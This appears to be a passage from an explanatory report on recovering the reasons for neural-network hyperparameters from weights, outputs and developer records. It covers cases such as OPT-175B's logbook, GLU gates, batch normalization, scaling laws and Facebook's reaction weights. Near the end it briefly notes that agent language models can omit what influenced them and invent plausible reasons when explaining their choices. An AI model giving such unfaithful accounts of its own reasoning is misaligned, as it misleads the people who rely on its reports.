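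Some of the traces are simple. A linear classifier given only summary statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, did almost as well as a deep network at identifying the training data and the optimizer. A sample of 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, was enough to predict most settings better than chance. The method of choosing starting weights left the clearest trace in these small samples, although training had since changed the weights.

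Settings that can take any value in a range are harder to recover. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, studied four collections of 4,970-parameter image classifiers. For settings with a few options, they measured how often their method chose the right one. For numerical settings, they used R², which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

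| Setting | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Function each unit applies | 87–90% | |
| Optimizer | 66–73% | |
| Learning rate | | 37–49% |
| Dropout (how often training switches units off at random) | | 23–38% |
| L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights) | | 20–28% |

Even an R² of 49% leaves a typical error about 71% as large as guessing the average every time would. The conditions were also favourable, because every network in these collections had the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. An outsider normally doesn't know the developer's seed. When Schürholt and colleagues varied the seed in other collections, it was much harder to tell from the raw weights how the starting weights had been chosen.

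A setting is also harder to identify when there are more possible answers. In *MLDS* (2021), the best classifiers identified a network's training set almost every time when there were five candidates. With 100 candidates, the best one was right 46% of the time. That is far better than the 1% expected from guessing, but a real developer's choice of data sets is unlimited.

### Values recovered from outputs

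*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) describes an attempt to recover models' settings without seeing their weights. The researchers trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits, discarded the inaccurate ones, and built a program that predicted 12 attributes of a classifier from its responses to 100 images. The program was right 80.1% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It identified the optimizer 79.3% of the time and the batch size 54.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing in each case.

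These results depended on detailed outputs. A simpler version of the program averaged 73.4% when it was given a probability for every digit, but only 39.5% when it was given just the most likely digit. All the classifiers had a learning rate of 0.1, so the experiment didn't test whether that setting can be recovered. A program of this kind can also choose only among the options it was trained on. If those are batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, it will pick one of them even when the developer used 100.

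Researchers have since recovered one setting, width, from commercial language models. Width is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token inside its layers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) confirmed for under $20 that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

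Carlini and colleagues tested their method on six open models, and its estimate of the width was off by at most one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it estimated 757, although the nominal width is 768. They found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions, so the method had correctly measured its behaviour. The outputs alone would not have revealed that its developers had chosen 768.

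Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated the width of 32 open models under restrictions like those that commercial services now impose. Their estimates had an average error of 23% and were exactly right for four models. When they started from the correct width, their estimates of the number of layers and of parameters had an average error of about 53% for models with at least three billion parameters, which is about 17 layers for a model with 32. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates only a minimum size for closed models. He calculates it from how accurately they continue famous texts, since the number of parameters limits how much text a model can memorise.

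### Different settings with nearly the same result

A model's width is easier to recover than its learning rate because the width is still part of the finished model. The learning rate affects only the path that training takes, and a change in another setting can compensate for a change in the learning rate.

Suppose the lender fits a linear regression by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small repeated steps, as in the loan model. In one direction the error has a curvature of 0.1, meaning that it changes gently. Each step covers a fixed share of the remaining distance to the best weights, equal to the step size times the curvature. With step size η, curvature h and t steps, the share of the original distance covered is:

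1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ

Training with a step size of 0.01 for 1,000 steps covers 63.23% of the distance to the best weights, while a step size of 0.02 for 500 steps covers 63.25%. Someone with the training data, the starting weights and very precise final weights could distinguish the two. Without the exact data they probably couldn't, because replacing a few loans in the file could easily change the weights by more than this difference. In a direction with a curvature of 10, both versions effectively reach the best weights, so the final weights in that direction can't be used to tell them apart.

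An analyst can still use the weights to rule out some step sizes, but only if they know the curvature, which depends on the training data. If another direction had a curvature of 150, a step size of 0.01 would halve the distance to the best weights at every step, but a step size of 0.02 would overshoot so far that the distance doubled. Training would then fail, so a working model could not have been trained with a step size of 0.02.

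*Immediate Derivatives Suffice for Online Recurrent Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in small networks that process sequences. One setting controlled how long information from earlier steps influenced the weight changes. At the standard learning rate, a conventional value of 0.95 for this setting left the networks unable to adapt when their task changed. With a retuned learning rate, they recovered at least 90% of their performance at every value tested. This result shows similar performance, not identical weights, so it is mainly a warning for anyone trying to infer settings from outputs.

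Weights are also hard to compare because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. The units in a layer of 100 can be arranged in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders without changing what the network computes. Eilertsen and colleagues note that the weights of two networks with the same settings may differ more than those of two networks with different settings. Their programs had to learn patterns from thousands of example networks, and nobody can train thousands of large language models for this purpose.

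### Measuring what a setting does

To learn what a setting does, developers can run a sweep, in which they train models with a range of values and compare the results. In an ablation, they remove one component or undo one choice and see how much performance falls. A variance decomposition calculates how much of the variation in a set of results is due to each setting and how much to interactions between settings.

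Suppose developers train four networks and get these accuracies:

| | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | 80% | 84% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 82% | 90% |

The overall average is 84%. Networks with the lower learning rate average 82% and those with the higher rate average 86%, two points either side of that. The averages for the two sizes are 81% and 87%, three points either side. If the two effects simply added up, the four accuracies would be 79%, 85%, 83% and 89%. Each actual accuracy differs from this by one point, which is the interaction between learning rate and size.

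The squares of these numbers are 4 for the learning rate, 9 for size and 1 for the interaction, which add up to the total variance of 14. The learning rate therefore accounts for 29% of the variance, size for 64% and the interaction for 7%.

In ablations of the best network, returning to the lower learning rate reduces performance by six points, and returning to 50 units reduces it by eight. Undoing both reduces it by only ten points, less than the sum of 14. This is because the larger network benefits more from the higher learning rate, and each separate ablation removes that extra benefit in full.

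The percentages also apply only to the values tested. If the developers had compared 90 units with 100, the accuracies might have been 83% and 84% at the lower learning rate and 89% and 90% at the higher one. The learning rate would then account for 97% of the variance and size for 3%. Size matters more than the learning rate only in the first comparison.

Settings interact in real networks too. Eilertsen and colleagues found that augmentation improved accuracy on most data sets when the networks began with well-scaled weights, but reduced it when they began with less suitable ones. Augmentation seemed to have little effect on average, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss this interaction.

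The setting with the worst average result can also produce the best single result. *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures* (2026) covers 3,938 combinations of network and settings, some of which used weight decay. This setting pulls weights towards zero during training. Combinations without weight decay had the lowest average accuracy, 52.29%, yet one of them had the highest accuracy of all, 86.45%. The researchers tested some values more often than others and did no significance test, so they presented these differences as observations rather than evidence that weight decay has an effect.

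A setting that works best on one set of data may not work best on another. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained 48 configurations on biological tasks and ranked them twice, once on data like the training data and once on the different kind of data expected in use. The two rankings agreed moderately or strongly for molecular properties, but had almost no relationship for one protein task. The network that did best in use was four times as wide as the one the first ranking favoured and had about twice the learning rate. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a setting "worked best in our tests" even if it performed poorly in use.

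Computing time limits all of these methods. Oh and colleagues needed 40 days on a single graphics chip to train their 10,000 digit classifiers, at about five minutes each, and covered only part of the 18,144 possible combinations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 33,000 hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second. The four-network grid would take about 133,000 hours. Testing every combination of ten settings with two values each would take 34 million hours, even without repeat runs to separate a setting's effect from luck. Developers therefore do most of their testing on small models and have to assume that the results hold for large ones.

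### Learning rates that work at several widths

There is a theory of when that assumption is justified for the learning rate. Normally, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues showed how to scale a network so that the best learning rate for a narrow version is close to the best for a much wider one.

The main idea is to keep the effect of each update the same size as a network gets wider. Adam, a popular optimizer, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each training step. Because a unit computes a weighted sum, these changes add up if all its weights shift in a helpful direction. With inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the sum changes by about 0.256 in a unit with 256 inputs, but by 1.024 in a unit with 1,024. A rate that worked well in the narrow network may therefore be too high in the wide one. Dividing it by four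 brings the change back to 0.256. Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for each part of a network, including its starting weights and outputs. Developers can then tune one base rate on a narrow network and use the rules to adjust it for a wider one.

This theory partly explains why a value works. It predicts that the best base rate will stay about the same as width changes, but not what that rate is, so developers still have to search for it on the small model.

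Later tests partly support the prediction. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) includes a small test on language models, some of which combine transformers with another type of sequence network. Researchers tried base rates of 0.3, 1 and 3 at widths of 256 and 1,024. Without weight decay, a rate of 1 was best at both widths for all three designs. With weight decay, 1 was again best except in one case, where a rate of 3 gave an error 0.1% lower. But because the tested rates are so far apart, the true best rate could have moved from 0.6 to 1.7 as the networks widened, and 1 might still have been the best of the three at both widths.

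*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that transfer became less robust with weight decay, probably because researchers don't yet understand how weight decay should change with width. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other test, in which training lasted only 2,000 steps, too few for weight decay to have its full effect on the wider networks. The theory is most reliable when only width changes, but developers of large models usually also change the amount of data and several other settings.

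### Why the weights don't contain the reasons

None of this shows why developers chose a setting. Training is a calculation, and repeating it with the same settings, data and random seed gives the same weights, apart from small differences in how chips round numbers. The developers' reasons are not an input to the calculation. If reasons affect the weights only through the settings, data and seed, then someone who knows all of these can learn nothing more about the reasons from the weights:

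P(reason | weights, settings) = P(reason | settings)

Here "settings" includes the data and the seed. The left side is the probability of a particular reason given the weights and the settings, and the right side is its probability given the settings alone.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 lenders leave the learning rate at a default of 0.1, and the other 40 run a search. If 30% of the searches also arrive at 0.1, 12 lenders use 0.1 because of a search and 60 use it by default. An auditor who knows only that a lender used 0.1 should conclude that the probability that the lender ran a search is 12 out of 72, or about 17%. Inspecting the weights can't change this figure, because all 72 lenders would get the same weights from the same data and seed.

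The weights can help an auditor who doesn't know the training settings. For instance, if they suggest a learning rate of 0.037, the developers probably didn't use a default of 0.1. But the weights help here only by revealing the setting, and a copy of the training script would be at least as informative about why the developers chose it.

The argument's assumption fails most obviously when the list of settings is incomplete. Suppose a lender publishes its learning rate and network size but doesn't mention that it removed all loans to students from the training data. The weights might reveal this, as the *MLDS* results suggest, and the missing loans might be a clue to what the lender wanted. But once the auditor knows which data the lender used, the weights again add nothing. The same applies if developers lower the learning rate halfway through training because progress has stalled. A complete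 list would include that change as well as the initial rate.

A second objection is that running the finished model can disprove a stated reason, such as the lender's claim that it set its cutoff to approve four applicants in ten. This is consistent with the equation, because an auditor could make the same check after retraining the model from its settings, data and seed. But retraining may be far too expensive, so in practice the weights can be valuable evidence even when they contain no additional information.

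A language model's training text might also include documents in which developers discuss the reasons for their choices, and the model could then repeat those reasons when asked. The information would come from the documents, so the assumption still holds for anyone who has the training data. For an outsider without that data, the model's answer would be a kind of hearsay. It might accurately reflect a document, or it might be a plausible reason that the model put together from discussions of other models. Tests of models' explanations of their own answers show how convincing such inventions can be.

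If the list is complete, the assumption is almost true by definition, because anything else that affected the weights would belong on the list. Few outsiders have such a list for a commercial model, so inspecting the weights may still be useful to them. But the equation shows that weights can reveal a reason only through facts about how the developers trained the model, and different reasons can lead to the same facts.

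### What the values suggest

A setting's value can still make some reasons for choosing it more likely than others. A learning rate of 0.001 is a common default for Adam, so it may mean that nobody tuned it. A rate of 0.00137 looks more like the result of a random search, which draws values from a range. Eilertsen and colleagues, for example, drew rates between 0.0002 and 0.005. A rate of 0.003 would fit a search that tried 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. These clues are weak because a developer might round off the result of a long search, or copy an odd-looking number from someone else's code without testing it.

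The widths of language models follow a clearer pattern. Ellis and colleagues round their estimates to the nearest multiple of 128, because real widths are almost always multiples of a power of two. The widths that Carlini and colleagues list for Meta's LLaMA models (4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192) are all multiples of 512. The width with the lowest possible error is unlikely to be such a round number every time, so the developers probably considered only a few convenient sizes. The numbers don't show whether they did this to suit their hardware, follow convention or make comparisons easier. But GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600, which is a multiple of 64 but not of 128, so rounding to the nearest multiple of 128 would give the wrong answer.

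An unusual number can look carefully chosen without revealing the reasons for the choice. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) gives an example from the 2020 US census. To protect people's privacy, the Census Bureau published deliberately imprecise statistics. A single number controlled the imprecision, with higher values giving more accuracy and less privacy. The Bureau chose 19.61. Its most vocal critics accepted that protecting privacy requires some loss of accuracy, but thought that this setting sacrificed far too much. Everyone in the dispute could see the number, but they couldn't tell from it how the Bureau had weighed accuracy against privacy.

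## Case histories of how settings were chosen

Notes that developers made while choosing a setting can explain why they picked a number like 19.61, but few developers publish such notes. In some cases, though, people gave a reason for a setting and researchers later tested it, or documents show what the official account omitted.

### Meta's logbook for OPT-175B

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with a 114-page logbook that its engineers had kept during training. The company said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was following published guidelines on responsible release.

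Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) state in *OPT* that their settings largely follow those of OpenAI's GPT-3, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. Training was still unstable, and the loss, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce, rose sharply several times. The engineers went back to a saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and carried on. Early in training they also lowered the cap on the size of each update's gradient from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

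The engineers said they made these changes to keep training stable, which is easy to believe. But when they lowered the learning rate, they also returned to an earlier point in training, so it is hard to tell how much the lower rate contributed to each recovery. Other researchers have since produced similar instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate, which supports the engineers' view.

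*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains unofficial notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the engineers. The notes describe a messier process than the paper does. Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months, and they made about ten false starts in the first month. They began with settings from other work in their lab and moved towards GPT-3's, often undoing changes they had just made. The eleventh attempt used their best guesses. They had no formal procedure for experiments and settled most questions by debate. The paper's statement that the settings follow GPT-3 is true, but it leaves out the month of trial and error.

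The notes also explain some settings that the paper only lists. For example, the paper gives ReLU as the function each unit applies, and Teague includes a switch to ReLU among the changes the team made while struggling with the eleventh attempt. The team stored numbers in a 16-bit format prone to numerical problems, instead of a safer one, because of an oversight.

Neither the paper nor the logbook explains the peak learning rate. In the paper's list of models, the rate falls from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.00008 for the one with 66 billion parameters, then rises to 0.00012 for the largest. GPT-3 used half the largest model's rate. The team was working under difficult conditions. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and *OPT 175B* estimates that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

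### Gated units and "divine benevolence"

Noam Shazeer, then at Google, took the opposite approach and offered no explanation at all for a design that most large language models now use. Part of each layer in a transformer multiplies its input x by a set of weights, applies a function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by a second set of weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first two steps with a gate:

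ordinary layer: max(0, xW₁) W₂

gated layer: (f(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying matching entries, so f(xW) controls how much of xV passes through. If an entry of xV is 2 and its gate is 0.1, the layer passes on 0.2. A gated layer has three sets of weights instead of two, so Shazeer reduced the number of units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters the same. He then trained a model with each version and measured its error on text it hadn't seen:

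| Version | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate with the original sigmoid function (GLU) | 1.663 |
| Gate with no function (bilinear) | 1.648 |
| Gate with ReLU (ReGLU) | 1.645 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

Every gated version beat every ungated one, even the version that multiplies two weighted sums without applying any function to either. Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

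He nevertheless had a sufficient reason to recommend gates, since they scored best, even though he couldn't explain why they work. Later evidence supports the recommendation. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), a GEGLU model reached a final loss of 1.807, compared with 1.865 for the standard transformer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for gates' success as poorly understood, and proposes an explanation based on condition numbers, which measure how much steeper a problem is in some directions than in others.

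*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SwiGLU became the most widely used version in recent language models, but Shazeer's results don't explain why. SwiGLU did worse than GEGLU in the table by 0.003, which is less than the variation he saw between repeated short runs. Google used SwiGLU in its PaLM model, and Meta credited PaLM when it used SwiGLU in LLaMA, so many later developers probably just copied a successful model.

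Shazeer also left out bias terms, the constants that a layer can add to its weighted sums, because the code he was building on omitted them. In a footnote, he adds that this was "also in the interest of ML fairness". This is a pun on "bias", but someone collecting developers' reasons could easily take it seriously.

### Batch normalization and its published rationale

The designers of batch normalization explained why it works, but their explanation was probably wrong. Batch normalization is a step between the layers of a network. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the values in the current batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then rescales and shifts the results using two learned parameters.

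Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and stated their rationale in the subtitle, "Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift". Internal covariate shift is the change in a layer's inputs when training adjusts the layers before it. Each layer has to keep adapting to new inputs, so they expected more stable inputs to speed up training.

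In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it and random noise added after each normalization step. The noise changed at every training step, which made the layers' inputs even less stable than in the network without normalization. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without.

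They also measured the shift by calculating how training would change a layer's weights, then updating all the earlier layers and calculating the change again. If batch normalization reduced the shift, the two results should have been closer together with it than without it, but they were often further apart.

Santurkar and colleagues argue instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. The slope at one point then better predicts the slope a short distance away, so training can safely take larger steps. Other kinds of normalization had a similar smoothing effect and worked about as well, even though they stabilized the inputs less.

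The experiment shows that batch normalization helps even when it doesn't stabilise the inputs. It doesn't show that unstable inputs are harmless, because the same noise completely prevented the network without batch normalization from training.

Researchers still haven't agreed on why batch normalization helps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that part of the benefit comes from separating the length of a layer's weight vector from its direction. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the smoothing and covariate-shift explanations complementary but considers smoothing easier to test. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) finds that batch normalization has the side effect of stopping some networks' weights from drifting steadily negative.

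Two textbooks, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), still present covariate shift as the problem that batch normalization solves. Ioffe and Szegedy may have described their aim accurately even if they were wrong about why the method works. A developer who gives the same reason for using batch normalization today may only be repeating a textbook.

### How large to make a language model

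Developers choose the size of a language model partly by calculation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small models and fitted formulas to their losses. They concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only about 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI cited this analysis when it trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens.

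In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise with more than 400 models and found instead that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. With ten times as much computing, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same amount of computing. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the computing used for GPT-3 would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on about one trillion tokens.

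Hoffmann and colleagues thought that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using the same learning rate schedule for training runs of different lengths. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the disagreement to other causes. Kaplan's team hadn't counted the computation in the model's last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start for small models, and hadn't tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. When Porian's team corrected these problems, their results agreed with Hoffmann's, even without carefully matching the schedule to the length of each run. Also in 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed much of the gap to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters, which matters most in small models.

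The reason for GPT-3's size was explicit and quantitative, but that reason depended on less prominent choices in the underlying experiments. Even the researchers who corrected the experiments' result seem to have misidentified the main cause of the error.

For OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues at Meta simply wanted models that roughly matched GPT-3's in size and performance, so that researchers could study something comparable. They had finished training before Hoffmann's paper came out. Even a size that wasted computing could still be right for matching GPT-3.

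### Facebook's weights for emoji reactions

Facebook's case shows how much an outsider can miss without internal documents. The company ranked posts in its news feed by predicting how users would respond and adding up the predicted responses, each multiplied by a weight that staff had chosen. In 2021, *The Washington Post* reported on documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, which showed that from 2017 an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" counted five times as much as a like. Other things being equal, a post expected to get 30 "angry" reactions would score 150 and rank above one expected to get 100 likes.

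Facebook gave weight to reactions when ranking posts because it reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. An employee warned at the time that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse, and a colleague replied that this was possible. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company lowered the weight on reactions in stages and set it to zero for anger in September 2020.

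The documents show why Facebook gave reactions more weight than likes, but the reporting doesn't explain why the weight was five rather than three or eight. The documents also show that staff had foreseen the problem, which a company would be unlikely to mention in a public account of its own decision.

### Writing the reasons down

Some developers now publish their reasons for choosing particular settings. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. The team first tested most changes one at a time in small models and kept those that helped. It also reported its mistakes, including a bug that forced it to restart the main training run after a trillion tokens.

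Marin, an open project that describes its experiments publicly before running them, published a retrospective on its eight-billion-parameter model. The retrospective explains, for instance, that the team increased the batch size by 50% partway through training to make better use of new hardware, which nobody could have inferred from the weights.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data, code and configuration files for its OLMo models, so outsiders can check whether a documented setting took effect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a repeat of one stage of OLMo 2's training. The configuration file specified a strength of 0.00001 for a penalty that keeps output scores from growing too large. But the training program never passed this number to the function that needed it, which used its default of 0.0001. An explanation of why 0.00001 was a good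 choice would therefore have been about a value that the program didn't use. The learning rate also reached zero slightly early, so the last 11 of the 23,852 updates changed nothing.

Written reasons are also useful because other people can test them. *Learning by Design* gives the example of designers who assumed that their image networks recognised objects by combining simple shapes into complex ones. Researchers who investigated this assumption found that the networks relied heavily on texture. *Learning by Design* also advises developers to note when they chose a design because of a limited computing budget, so that they can reconsider the design if the budget grows.

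AI agents can keep more complete records than people do. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the error falls. The log includes scores and lists failed attempts as well as successful ones. Because the rule for keeping changes is public, the log is good evidence of why the agent kept a change.

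The log is weaker evidence of why the agent tried a change or why the change helped. The agent is a language model, and experiments with planted hints show that such models can omit what influenced them when they explain their choices. Some apparent improvements are luck. If an agent tries 100 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, it will keep about five of them, each with a plausible reason. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would expose most of these. Researchers can also restart the agent from the same point with a piece of information removed and see whether it still makes the same edit, which is impossible with a human engineer.

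### Kinds of reason

Some settings in these cases were derived, while others were found by search, inherited from earlier models, dictated by hardware limits or guessed. Shazeer derived the figure of 2,048 units by keeping the number of parameters the same, and anyone who accepts that constraint can repeat the calculation, since 3 × 2,048 equals 2 × 3,072. Kaplan's recommendation was also derived, but from measurements that later researchers disputed.

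When researchers choose a setting by search, they choose it because of how it compared with the other values they tried. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports that the researchers tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.001 and chose 0.0004 because of its error on held-out data and its stable training. That comparison may fully explain why they used 0.0004 rather than one of the other two, though a value they didn't try, such as 0.0003, might have done better. It doesn't explain why they tried those three values, which is often a matter of habit.

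When developers copy a setting, explaining it requires finding out why an earlier developer chose it. The OPT engineers copied their method of choosing random starting weights from Nvidia's Megatron-LM training code and most of their other settings from GPT-3. Copying can be sensible because a proven setting is less likely to ruin an expensive run. But if everyone copies, a setting can become standard without anyone comparing it with the alternatives.

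Hardware and money often decide the remaining settings. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports a $5,000 limit for the main training run. Only 20% of the text in the long first stage came from documents of more than 4,096 tokens, and training on 8,192-token passages throughout would have cost an estimated 9% to 17% more. The team used the longer passages only in the final stage, which added 1% to 2% to the cost. At the workshop Teague attended, Boris Dayma said his team had used the largest batches that fit in memory, and had dropped weight decay because it slowed training and was one more setting to tune.

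In *LLM-jp* (2024), a Japanese team explains that nobody fully understood why training sometimes diverges, so developers had to rely largely on trial and error.

Many settings were chosen for more than one kind of reason. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, reports cutting the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.0005 because progress was slowing. That explains why the rate was lowered, but not why it was divided by five. The Japanese team had only 270 billion tokens but planned its learning rate schedule for a trillion because it expected to get more data later. An outsider who saw only the schedule and the amount of data might take this for a mistake.

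### How far to trust developers' accounts

Even sincere developers can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 people picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by observing the actual causes.

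A developer might similarly say that a network has 100 units because the task is moderately complex, when they chose 100 because it was a round number. But the experiment is a poor model for some decisions about settings. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can be right about why they did something when the real cause is obvious and plausible. An engineer who lowers the learning rate minutes after the loss shoots up, and writes this down, is probably right about the reason. If asked two years later why the first rate was 0.00012, the same engineer may well have to reconstruct an answer.

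Notes from the time are better evidence than later recollections, especially if they include abandoned attempts and disagreements. Developers are more reliable about what they did than about why it worked. Ioffe and Szegedy knew what they intended batch normalization to do, but other researchers had to run experiments to test whether it worked for that reason.

### Four meanings of "unknowable"

People who call the reason for a setting unknowable may mean that someone is withholding it. Facebook's reasons were secret until Haugen disclosed them. Judson and Feigenbaum give the example of DUAL_EC_DRBG, a cryptographic random-number generator. Someone almost certainly chose its constants to create a hidden weakness, and many researchers believe that the US National Security Agency was responsible. The people who chose such a number know the reason, so a leak, court order or disclosure rule could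 reveal it.

The record of why a team chose a setting can also be lost. Agaram's developers lost the final saved copy of an earlier model when its machine shut itself down, and the messages in which a team discussed its settings can disappear just as easily. A disclosure rule doesn't help once those messages are gone, although backups would have preserved them.

Sometimes nobody ever put the reason into words. Zhang and colleagues excluded some parts of the Pile, a text collection, because they made training a smaller model less stable, and others because they "were otherwise deemed unsuitable". Someone on the team may have had a specific objection to each of the others, or only a general impression. If an interviewer asked years later, that person might unknowingly invent a reason, as Nisbett and Wilson described.

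In other cases, the setting was not a considered choice, so no archive or interview could reveal a deeper reason for it. The OPT engineers overlooked the safer number format, and a programming error set the penalty to 0.0001 in the repeat of OLMo 2's training. An auditor who insists on a deeper reason is likely to get a made-up one. An outsider with only the finished model can't tell the four situations apart.

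In a 2010 paper on climate models, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that it becomes impossible to say which past choice is responsible for a model's success or failure. Scientists build these models over decades and adjust the parts to work together. For example, they might adjust the cloud settings until the whole model matches observed temperatures, and the new settings may partly cancel an error in the ocean part of the model. Later teams then build on the result.

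Even good records of why someone made each choice wouldn't show what each one contributed. Neural networks can have the same problem. At the start of the final stage of Agaram's training, the developers lowered the learning rate, changed the mixture of texts and lengthened the passages all at once. The loss dropped, and *Agaram 2.5B* acknowledges that the curve doesn't show how much each change contributed. The developers could find out by repeating the final stage with different combinations of the changes, which is affordable for a model that cost under $5,000 to train, but rarely for one the size of OPT-175B.

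## Surveys, disclosures and legal duties to give reasons

An outsider who wants to know why developers chose a setting needs a record of the choice. Surveys count how many records give a setting's value or describe how someone searched for it, but rarely how many give reasons. These counts are still useful, because researchers who leave out a value are unlikely to have explained it.

### How researchers tune, and what they report

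*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) asked authors at two leading conferences how they ran their experiments. Response rates were 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR. According to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, which cites the survey, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers tuned their hyperparameters. Only 7% at NeurIPS and 6% at ICLR used anything more sophisticated than manual tuning, random search or grid search.

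Almost half of those who tuned did it by hand, changing a value, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. A search program can easily record everything it tries, but manual tuning leaves a record only if the researcher takes notes. The reasons for many of these settings may therefore have existed only in someone's memory.

The searches were also small. Researchers typically tuned three to five hyperparameters by training fewer than 50 models, while a full grid with three values for each of four hyperparameters needs 81. They may be truthful in saying they chose a setting because it scored best, but they had often compared it with only a few others. Actual practice may be worse than the replies suggest, since more than half of the authors didn't respond, and those who had tuned carelessly had less reason to.

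Reading the papers themselves avoids this problem. Arnold, Biedebach and colleagues (2024), in *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models*, examined 64 papers that used machine learning in three leading political science journals between 2016 and 2021. They checked whether a reader could learn the final hyperparameter values, and how the researchers had tuned them, from the paper or its appendix:

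| | Tuning described | Tuning not described |
|---|---|---|
| Values reported | 13 papers | 15 papers |
| Values not reported | 2 papers | 34 papers |

More than half of the papers gave neither. Some of the missing values may be in the published code, which Arnold and colleagues excluded because reviewers don't usually look at it. Even the 13 complete papers may not give reasons, because a paper counted as complete if it described the search, whether or not it explained why the search covered those values.

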